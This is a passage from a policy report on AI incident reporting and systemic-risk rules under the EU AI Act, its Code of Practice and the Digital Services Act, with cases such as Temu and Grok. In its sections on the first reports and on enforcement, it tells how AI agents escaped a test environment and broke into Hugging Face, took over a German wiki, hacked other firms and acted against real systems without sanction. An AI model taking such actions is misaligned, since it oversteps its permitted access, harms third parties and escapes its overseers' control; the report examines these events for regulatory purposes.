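Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue in detail for AI reporting systems like those for medicines and transport. They argue that regulators lack a standard way to track what AI does once people use it, and so struggle to tell real dangers from speculative ones. A report that a named product injured a patient on a certain date justifies a recall much better than a forecast that many products might someday fail together.

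Reporting can also find problems that tests before release are likely to miss. Suppose a drug has a dangerous side effect in one patient out of 10,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of producing a case. Once a million people take the drug, there will be about a hundred cases, and if doctors report enough of them, the regulator can act. The same problem arises with AI models, and it is harder to solve because customers adapt them to uses their developers never tested.

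A clear trigger for reporting makes it easier to hold a company accountable. If a patient dies and the company knew but filed nothing, an authority can prove the breach with a few dates and emails. It would be much harder to prove that a company paid too little attention to the stability of the health system. Reporting also costs the state less than licensing or routine audits, which matters for bodies with small budgets, such as the US government's AI Safety Institute, which had $10 million in 2024. Agencies for medicines and road safety can already recall dangerous products, but Gailmard and colleagues argue that they often lack information about where AI is causing harm.

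People in aviation learn a lot from events in which nobody was hurt. Pilots in the United States can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Gailmard and colleagues propose that AI also have voluntary reporting, with compulsory reports only for a short list of severe events. They warn that a broad or vague duty to report could flood regulators with poor reports. In its draft, the European Commission gives much the same reason for limiting reports of fundamental rights infringements to those that are significant and large-scale.

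### The first reports

No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under these laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in 2027. The public record for 2026 therefore consists mostly of two episodes, both involving OpenAI.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians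 and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in similar ones.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Three of the law's four triggers require actual harm, usually a death or injury. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

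In the second episode, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own chatter, and the company filed a serious incident report with the Commission. Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells compliance training, doubts that the Act required a report, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious harm to property. The Commission confirmed the report in September but did not say when it had received it or which article it came under. The wiki activity dated from the spring, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

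In these cases OpenAI reported events near or below the legal threshold, which is encouraging. But Hugging Face had already made its breach public, so that case gives little evidence of whether companies report incidents that nobody else knows about. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Some of those incidents may have been too minor to report, but the regulator still had to ask for the total after more than a year of compulsory reporting.

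### Harm that produces no report

When hospitals all come to depend on the same AI model, no incident has occurred for them to report. Experts disagree about whether reporting rules should cover such diffuse problems. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts at which some considered rapid job losses from automation a reportable harm, while others saw them as a sign of systems working normally.

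The EU's definition can also miss a sudden failure of a whole system. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, and the European Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include medical records that nobody can restore and power substations that take years to replace. If an AI failure closed every emergency department in a country for 15 hours, as long as the AWS outage of October 2025 lasted, it would not meet this part of the definition if they all then reopened. It would count if patients died or were seriously harmed, but somebody would first have to link each case to the software.

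The Act covers discrimination better. The Commission's draft treats a hiring system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity as reportable, even though no single rejection is itself the incident. But reporting still depends on one system having a visible fault. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, some applicants got no interview anywhere, yet no firm would have had an incident to report.

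Responsibility can also be hard to trace. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third build it into a product, and a hospital configure it. The Future Society describes how confidentiality clauses prevent these parties from seeing one another's data, so each can plausibly blame the others. Investigators often cannot tell which base model was involved or where else it is in use. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model that it cannot get itself. However, the AI Office has 30 days to supply the information, while the authority must take its first measures within seven days.

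Companies also have reasons to stay silent, because reporting an incident can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and a fine that they would avoid if nobody heard about it. To encourage reporting, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes. In practice, according to The Future Society, AI incidents have come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Public databases built from news stories are also biased towards the incidents that journalists notice.

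The most serious problem is that the first reported failure may already be a disaster, as could happen if all hundred hospitals share one model. Reporting near misses is the best answer, because aviation accidents usually have the same causes as close calls, which are much more common. Nobody knows whether similar warnings will precede AI disasters. The Hugging Face breach looks like such a warning, but California's law did not require anyone to report it.

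### What a reporting form would need

Defenders of incident reporting can reply that regulators who combine reports from many companies can see patterns that no single company can. Suppose a fault in one base model causes twenty serious incidents in a year, four in each of five countries. If each incident has a 10% chance of being reported and a regulator needs two reports to notice a pattern, the chance that any regulator notices is about 24% if the countries keep their reports to themselves and 61% if they pool them. Better reporting would help even more. If companies reported half of the incidents, at least one country would almost certainly have two reports without any pooling.

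All of this assumes that a regulator can tell when two reports concern the same base model. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has boxes for the product's name, serial number, software version and estimated number of affected users. It has none for the general-purpose model inside the product, the cloud service it runs on or other products that share either. The "model" box sits beside the catalogue number and appears to mean the product's model, not the AI model. A careful provider might mention the base model in the free-text description, but a regulator would have to search for it there.

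New York's form will be even shorter. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers report on their own models, so the model should be easy to identify, but the list doesn't include who else depends on it.

A reporting form that could reveal systemic risk would need to record the base model and its version, the main suppliers and the other places where the same combination is in use. It would also need a way to mark near misses, and categories that regulators in different countries share. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has written a common reporting framework for this purpose, and the Commission plans to align with it where possible. The OECD also defines an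 incident more broadly than the AI Act does, including a "circumstance or series of events", which leaves more room for harm that builds up slowly.

With such a form, regulators could borrow a method from drug safety. Suppose 40 reports concern products built on one model, and 12 of these involve missed heart attacks. Another 360 reports concern products built on other models, and 18 of those involve missed heart attacks. The proportional reporting ratio is

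(12 / 40) ÷ (18 / 360) = 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6.

Missed heart attacks make up six times as large a share of the reports for the first model, which is a good reason to investigate it. The regulator can make this comparison without knowing how many patients each model has assessed.

But the method fails when all the models share the same weakness. If every company's model misses the same heart attacks, the ratio is 1 and does not reveal the fault. To find it, a regulator would have to compare hospitals that use AI with hospitals that do not, including many that have never had an incident to report.

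## The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

Hospitals that share a weakness may never have an incident to report, so someone has to look for the weakness before anyone is hurt. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to look for such risks in their own models. The Act is the best-known AI law to use the term "systemic risk", but its definition is quite different from the one used in finance.

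### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU's market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their products. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

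The value chain runs from the company that trains a model to the companies that build products on it and the people who use those products. This part of the definition is closest to the idea of systemic risk in finance, because a flaw in one model can appear in hundreds of products, much as hundreds of banks can hold the same bad type of security. But the definition describes risk spreading from a model down to its users, and does not mention unrelated models that fail in the same way.

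Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk can affect the market through the models' reach, or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU passed the Act under its power to harmonize the internal market, which may explain why the definition mentions the market. If "market" means only commerce, the risk from a model that misleads voters might not qualify, since the damage is hard to express in money. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the market because law creates and shapes it, but they would rather delete the market requirement altogether.

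The most difficult word is "specific", which Hacker and colleagues show could have three meanings:

- A new kind of risk. Only risks that older models do not pose at all would count. This would exclude nearly everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- A higher level of risk. A risk would count if the most advanced models made it significantly greater. An old model might give a terrorist a little help with a biological weapon, and a new one much more.
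- A risk from any ability that advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Large-scale discrimination and hallucinations could then count, because they come from abilities as basic as writing text.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the last of these meanings, but they conclude that "systemic risk" in the Act refers to a higher level of risk. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if those capabilities meant ordinary text generation.

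As models hallucinate less, it becomes harder to call hallucinations a systemic risk under the Act, even if many more people rely on the better models and the total harm grows. Hacker and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Providers could still argue over whether a better model's falsehoods are more dangerous because they are more convincing.

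The definition also doesn't specify a system that might break down. If an outdated model failed in all hundred hospitals on the same night, Kaufman and Scott would consider it a systemic failure, but the risk might not be "systemic" under Article 3(65).

### Which models the Act covers

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

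The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The threshold applies to the total number of operations rather than operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each performed 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in about 29 days.

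Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴,

which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the model would be just above it.

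A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the provider can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of some special characteristic, and that the Commission must publish a list of the models in the category. If providers could not object, a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as a systemic risk merely because it was advanced.

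Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, the types of input and output, the model's performance and autonomy, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

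These criteria measure size fairly well but, unlike the international guidance for finance, do not consider how hard a model would be to replace. Suppose the hundred hospitals' triage software runs on a small general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Training it took about a twentieth of the compute threshold, and a hundred hospitals are 1% of the 10,000 business users in the criteria. The Commission could still try to designate the model, but the Annex gives it little reason to. If the model can only sort patients, it is not a general-purpose model and cannot be designated.

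The amendments of July 2026 left the threshold at 10²⁵. Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. At fourfold growth, the largest models in three years would use 64 times as much as today's largest, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but developers are also learning to get the same capabilities from less training, which is a reason to lower it.

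Raising the threshold would also create what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". An older model could drop out of the category because newer models had overtaken it, even though hospitals still used it and its risks were unchanged.

### Following the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55. They must test the model by current standards, including attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

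The practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). A company training a model that will pass the threshold must write a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The company also runs quick tests at chosen points during development, so that it can find dangerous abilities before the model is finished.

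It then identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model could make it much easier to build or use them, or make an attack more destructive.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
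- Harmful manipulation. The model could distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, using the same five broad areas of harm as Article 3(65). It considers how fast each harm could spread, whether it could cause further harm and how hard it would be to reverse. Hacker and colleagues criticize the Code for leaving discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to this open-ended search, where a company may give them little attention. The Commission seems to take these threats more seriously, since *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists them beside the four compulsory risks.

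To analyze a risk such as cyber offence, the company studies outside evidence, tests the model and works out step by step how an attack could happen. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Tests can include human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. The company keeps collecting evidence after release, because customers may find uses its testers did not think of.

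Next, the company decides how much risk to accept, since the Code does not set a level. It defines risk tiers, usually by capability; one tier might cover models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. At least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has reached, so that the company has planned for the next step. The company must also leave a safety margin, and it may release the model only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable.

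If a risk is too high, the company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or give access to only a few trusted customers at first. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. If these measures are not enough, the company must not release the model, or must restrict or withdraw it if it is already in use.

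The company explains all this in a report that it gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It must update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because customers have begun to use the model in a materially different way. In principle, the company might have to update the report if many hospitals quickly adopted the model. This requirement is one of the few parts of the Code that could address growing dependence on a model, but only if the company notices the change and considers it important.

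Providers may use the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act, but only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, and the wording of Article 55 supports it. Hacker and colleagues instead describe signatories as benefiting from the presumption. The July 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that have not signed it. Those companies must show compliance by other adequate means.

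### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Article 55 applies to all these companies if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, but the AI Office cannot hold a company to a framework that the company did not commit to writing.

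The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office and can alert it to models that should be designated as having systemic risk.

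On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, reports more than thirty recipients.

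The Commission's tone sharpened in September after news of further incidents with OpenAI's agents. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, according to Euronews (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). No fine, restriction or recall appears to have followed.

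Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to these cases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This could make the Act harder to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents ran partly on an unreleased model during an internal test.

The best-known enforcement therefore began with incidents, though the duties do not depend on them. The requests to more than thirty companies could become more systemic if the AI Office compares the answers and looks for weaknesses the companies share. The office has also opened a confidential channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models to report violations by the models' providers. These businesses know which models they depend on, which the providers may not know.

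### One model at a time

Despite its wording, the Act works much like the microprudential regulation that Borio described. Each provider examines its own model and keeps the risk to a level the provider considers acceptable. Nobody starts from the total risk that society could tolerate and divides it among the models.

The difference can be large. Suppose twenty companies each accept a 1% chance per year that their model contributes to a disaster. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

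1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

To keep the total risk at 1%, each company would have to accept a risk of no more than about 0.05%. As in the hospital example, a shared weakness would make bad years rarer but worse. A regulator would need to know whether the companies shared a weakness, and it might not be able to learn this from twenty separate reports, even if each one was excellent.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems and the number of people who use a model. But a provider has no good way to discover whether its model makes the same errors as a competitor's. Kim and colleagues needed answers from hundreds of models to measure how often their errors coincided. The AI Office receives reports from many providers and could do similar work, but Article 55 does not require anyone to combine those reports.

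Hacker and colleagues object that decades of research on finance traced systemic risk to interactions between institutions, while the Act ties it to the abilities of a single model. They also point out that less advanced models can do widespread harm, such as the image generators well behind the frontier that people have used to make sexual images of others without consent. In their view, the Act conflates what systemic risk is with which companies should have extra duties.

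Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires made a related criticism of the draft Act as it stood in February 2023. In their chapter of *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2024), they argued that the draft's central category, "high risk", left out the danger that AI could destabilize finance. Financial firms buy AI from a few large technology companies, so one supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once, and firms locked in to a supplier might be unable to switch. Regulators also lacked complete data on who depended on whom.

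Keller and colleagues rejected two possible defences of the draft Act, that a general AI law should leave finance to financial regulators and that other risks deserved priority. They argued that existing financial rules did not cover the problem either. The final Act added the category of models with systemic risk, so part of their criticism is out of date. But the rules for that category still do not require anyone to map which banks or hospitals depend on which models. Hacker and colleagues cite Keller's work for the view that the Act's concepts of risk remain below the macro level.

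Carey objects that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law. "High-impact" means as capable as the best existing models, so the standard rises whenever someone builds a better one, and regulators can confirm a model's capabilities only in retrospect. Carey compares this with EU rules on fishing nets, an example of how a law based on the science of its time can end up protecting the wrong thing. The rules required a mesh that let small fish escape, but scientists later came to doubt the idea because catching the largest fish left a weaker stock to breed.

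Carey also argues that the Act lets companies decide what systemic risk means, and that they will favour risks they can measure with technical tests. The final Code partly addresses the first concern, because its independent drafters required all signatories to consider four specific risks. It does not address the second. Three of the four risks concern dangerous technical abilities, and each company decides what level of each risk is acceptable.

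Carey's most practical criticism is about the Act's distinction between models and systems, the products that companies build on models. The provider of a model with systemic risk has many duties, but a company that builds a chatbot on it may only have to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless the Act classes the chatbot's use as high-risk. Yet the harm usually happens when people use the product. Carey admits that extending the duties to every such company would burden small businesses and scatter responsibility among them.

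### Why regulate by capability

The European Union had good reasons to start with the models. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's abilities come from its training and that every product built on it inherits them. A single developer can test a model for knowledge of dangerous viruses before release. If the rules applied only to finished products, thousands of businesses would each have to test for the same ability, usually with less expertise and less access to the model.

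Capability is also easier to measure than the stability of a society. A test can show whether a model finds flaws in software, but there is no accepted measure of how close a country's hospitals are to failing together. Computing power is a cruder measure than a test, but a company can estimate it before training begins and so know in advance whether the duties will apply. Carey is right that the threshold reveals little about what the risk is, but the law also needs to let companies know whether they are covered.

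Even Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may choose a threshold for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies, giving everyone a clear rule or focusing enforcement on the most likely sources of harm.

The most important argument is that the gravest harm may come from one model. If a model gives a terrorist the missing steps for a biological weapon, the danger does not depend on how many hospitals use it or whether other models make the same mistakes. A second supplier can keep half the hospitals working when one model fails, but more suppliers would not reduce this danger, because a terrorist with twenty models to choose from needs only one with poor safeguards. Inspecting every capable model separately is the right method for this kind of risk, although the acceptable risk for each should still depend on how many there are.

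There is evidence that single models pose a real danger. Schwab and colleagues report that in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. These events are evidence about loss of control and cyber offence, two of the risks the Code requires providers to assess. They do not support the idea that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm.

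The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and then state separately which models have duties under Article 55. This would keep the clear threshold, and the law would no longer imply that a shared triage model is too old to pose a systemic risk. The change alone would not make the hospitals safer, because someone would still have to be given the duty to watch for risks outside the threshold and the information to do so.

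### Similar duties in other countries

Schwab and colleagues searched for duties of this kind in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. They examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to July 30, 2026, and checked their findings with experts on each jurisdiction.

Their test for a systemic-risk duty is broader than the EU's definition. A provision qualifies if it directs someone to assess risks from general-purpose AI to a system, a sector or society, above the level of any single use or affected person. The harm must be severe enough to plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or disrupt a sector. Dependence on a few suppliers also counts if it could impair a sector and seriously damage the real economy. A duty to monitor how many hospitals depend on one general-purpose model could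 therefore pass the test, whatever the model's size.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one such provision, but only four had put any into binding law.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | AI businesses, including model developers |
| Brazil | 3 | Courts that adopt AI, and distributors of synthetic campaign material |
| European Union | 1 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
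| Australia | 1 | Suppliers of certain internet services |

Only the EU and South Korea impose binding duties on companies that develop models. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would also impose duties on providers, but none had passed. The number of provisions in a law is a poor guide to its strength, since one article can require more of companies than five others combined.

South Korea's law does not include any of the catastrophic risks that dominate the EU's Code. Its provisions concern critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. That list is closer to the systems people depend on, and so to what systemic risk means in finance. But Schwab and colleagues find that only the EU connects a provider's assessment to enforceable follow-up.

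Elsewhere, governments mostly give the task to themselves. Public authorities have the duty in 46% of the provisions, and the United Kingdom alone accounts for a third of those. None of the provisions for authorities applies before a model's release. In one of the British provisions, the country's competition regulator committed in 2024 to monitoring partnerships between companies in the market for foundation models, the large models that others build on. This provision comes closer to macroprudential supervision than nearly all the others because it concerns the connections between firms, though it puts no duty on the firms themselves.

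Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to share the result of an assessment with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not require this. When the assessor is a company, a regulator may therefore never learn what it found or be able to combine it with the findings of others. This matters little when the assessor is itself the authority.

These counts describe legal texts, not what companies and regulators do. Schwab and colleagues also based their tests partly on the EU AI Act, so the EU's good scores are less surprising.

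European rules could also spread without other countries copying them. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that signatories will follow the Code everywhere because maintaining a different version of a model for each market is expensive. Others reply that compliance consists mostly of documents, and a company can cheaply write detailed reports for Europe and short ones for everyone else. If they are right, hospitals in Nairobi and Paris may use the same model while Kenya's regulator sees none of the evidence that the AI Office receives.

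## Systemic-risk duties for large online platforms in the EU

The AI Act applies extra rules to models mainly on the basis of what they can do. An older EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, bases its rules instead on how many people use an online service and how the service affects them. It covers social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines, and a service can fall under its strictest rules without using any advanced AI. The European Commission has enforced those rules since 2023, so there is more evidence about how they work in practice than for the AI Act.

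### Which services and which risks

Under Article 33, the Commission designates a service as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

Article 34 then requires the company to look for systemic risks in four categories:

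- The spread of illegal content, including illegal goods.
- Harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of children.
- Harm to public debate, elections and public security.
- Gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being.

Systemic risks can come from a platform's design, its algorithms or how people use it. They are not defined by technical capability, so a simple video recommender can be a source of systemic risk just as a frontier model can.

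The DSA can therefore deal with gradual harm, which incident-based laws usually miss. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission objected to the way TikTok's main feed reacts to what people watch (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Somebody who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them, and the Commission believes this can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. Every video in the sequence could be legal and fairly harmless by itself, so no company would file an incident report about any of them.

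Once a company has found a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The company can redesign the service, change what its algorithms recommend, hire more moderators or label deepfakes. The law leaves the choice to the company, but the Commission can decide that the measures are too weak.

### From an assessment to a fine

A designated company must assess its risks at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It sends the assessment to the Commission. At least once a year it must also pay an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the DSA. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the company has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The company must publish the assessment and the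 audit within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential details. The public may thus wait more than a year to read an assessment.

Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, went through the whole process. The Commission designated it in May 2024, and Temu produced a risk assessment that October. The Commission opened its investigation on October 31, 2024, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln*. In July 2025, when Temu had 93.7 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission announced preliminary findings. They drew on a mystery shopping exercise that found customers were very likely to encounter baby toys and small electronics that broke EU rules, according to Fortune (2025).

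On May 28, 2026, the Commission fined Temu €200 million. The Commission explained in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and had failed to examine whether its recommendations were promoting illegal products. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover (Brussels Signal, *Temu fined €200 million over sale of illegal goods*, 2026).

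Temu's offence was to assess its risks badly, so the Commission did not have to show that a particular toy had injured a particular child. This differs from the incident-based laws and is the strongest evidence so far that a regulator can enforce a duty to look for systemic risk.

But the process is slow. The fine came 19 months after the assessment and settled only one of the investigation's four parts, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). Temu then had until August 28 to propose a plan to fix the problem. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide. On that timetable, the dispute over Temu's 2024 assessment would end in late October 2026, when two more assessments would already be due.

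### What auditors and researchers can find

Auditors are supposed to catch weak assessments sooner. The accounting firm KPMG compared published audits and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties in the 2024/2025 round. They were especially critical of how platforms handled users' complaints, warnings from approved organisations and people who misused the service. By contrast, the Commission's requests for information mostly concerned how platforms assessed and reduced systemic risk.

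One likely reason is that some duties are easier to audit than others. An auditor can sample complaints and count how many the platform answered. Criticising a risk assessment may require the auditor to identify a danger the company missed and report it to a paying client.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets outside researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform is established, which is Ireland for many American companies. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result and can keep the data safe. It then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

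This procedure began only in October 2025, so it has had little time to produce results. The DSA also gives researchers a simpler right to access public data, and platforms have resisted that too. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. The part of its Temu investigation on researchers' data access has been open since October 2024.

### Grok on X

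Grok, the chatbot on X, has become a difficult test of the DSA. X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed, and the images spread on X.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. That figure, which excludes images of adults, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

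Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports X produced under the DSA. None assessed Grok or mentioned it as a possible risk. In one, X called sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the problem under control and rated it a "low risk item". The reports' discussion of protecting minors was mostly about users' ages and children's access to X, although a child whose photograph somebody else uploads may never have had an account.

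Vergnolle examines the legal and technical links between Grok and X, and rejects the possible argument that Grok is a separate product. She finds that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers. If she is right, X should have assessed it every year.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the network. This second question is particularly important because the law could have prevented the harm at that point. Someone assessing a tool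 that edits photographs of strangers on request would probably have quickly identified nudity as a risk.

xAI, the company that developed Grok, announced technical restrictions that January. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok.com, according to a *Wired* investigation that Clubic describes in *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Grok.com is a separate website from X, so the Commission may also have to decide how far X's duties extend beyond X itself.

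As of early December 2026, more than ten months after opening the investigation, the Commission had not announced a decision. The earlier €120 million fine did not concern Grok. Judging by the date and subject of the breaches it was meant to correct, the DSA compliance plan that the Commission approved in July did not concern Grok either.

### The ban on nudification apps

While the investigation continued, lawmakers changed the AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, as well as those that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which applies to both selling and using such a system.

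The version of the ban that the Parliament and national governments agreed in May covers tools built for this purpose, systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it, and deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system for more than purely personal activity (summarised in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Selling a general chatbot with poor safeguards can therefore break the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a higher percentage than under the DSA.

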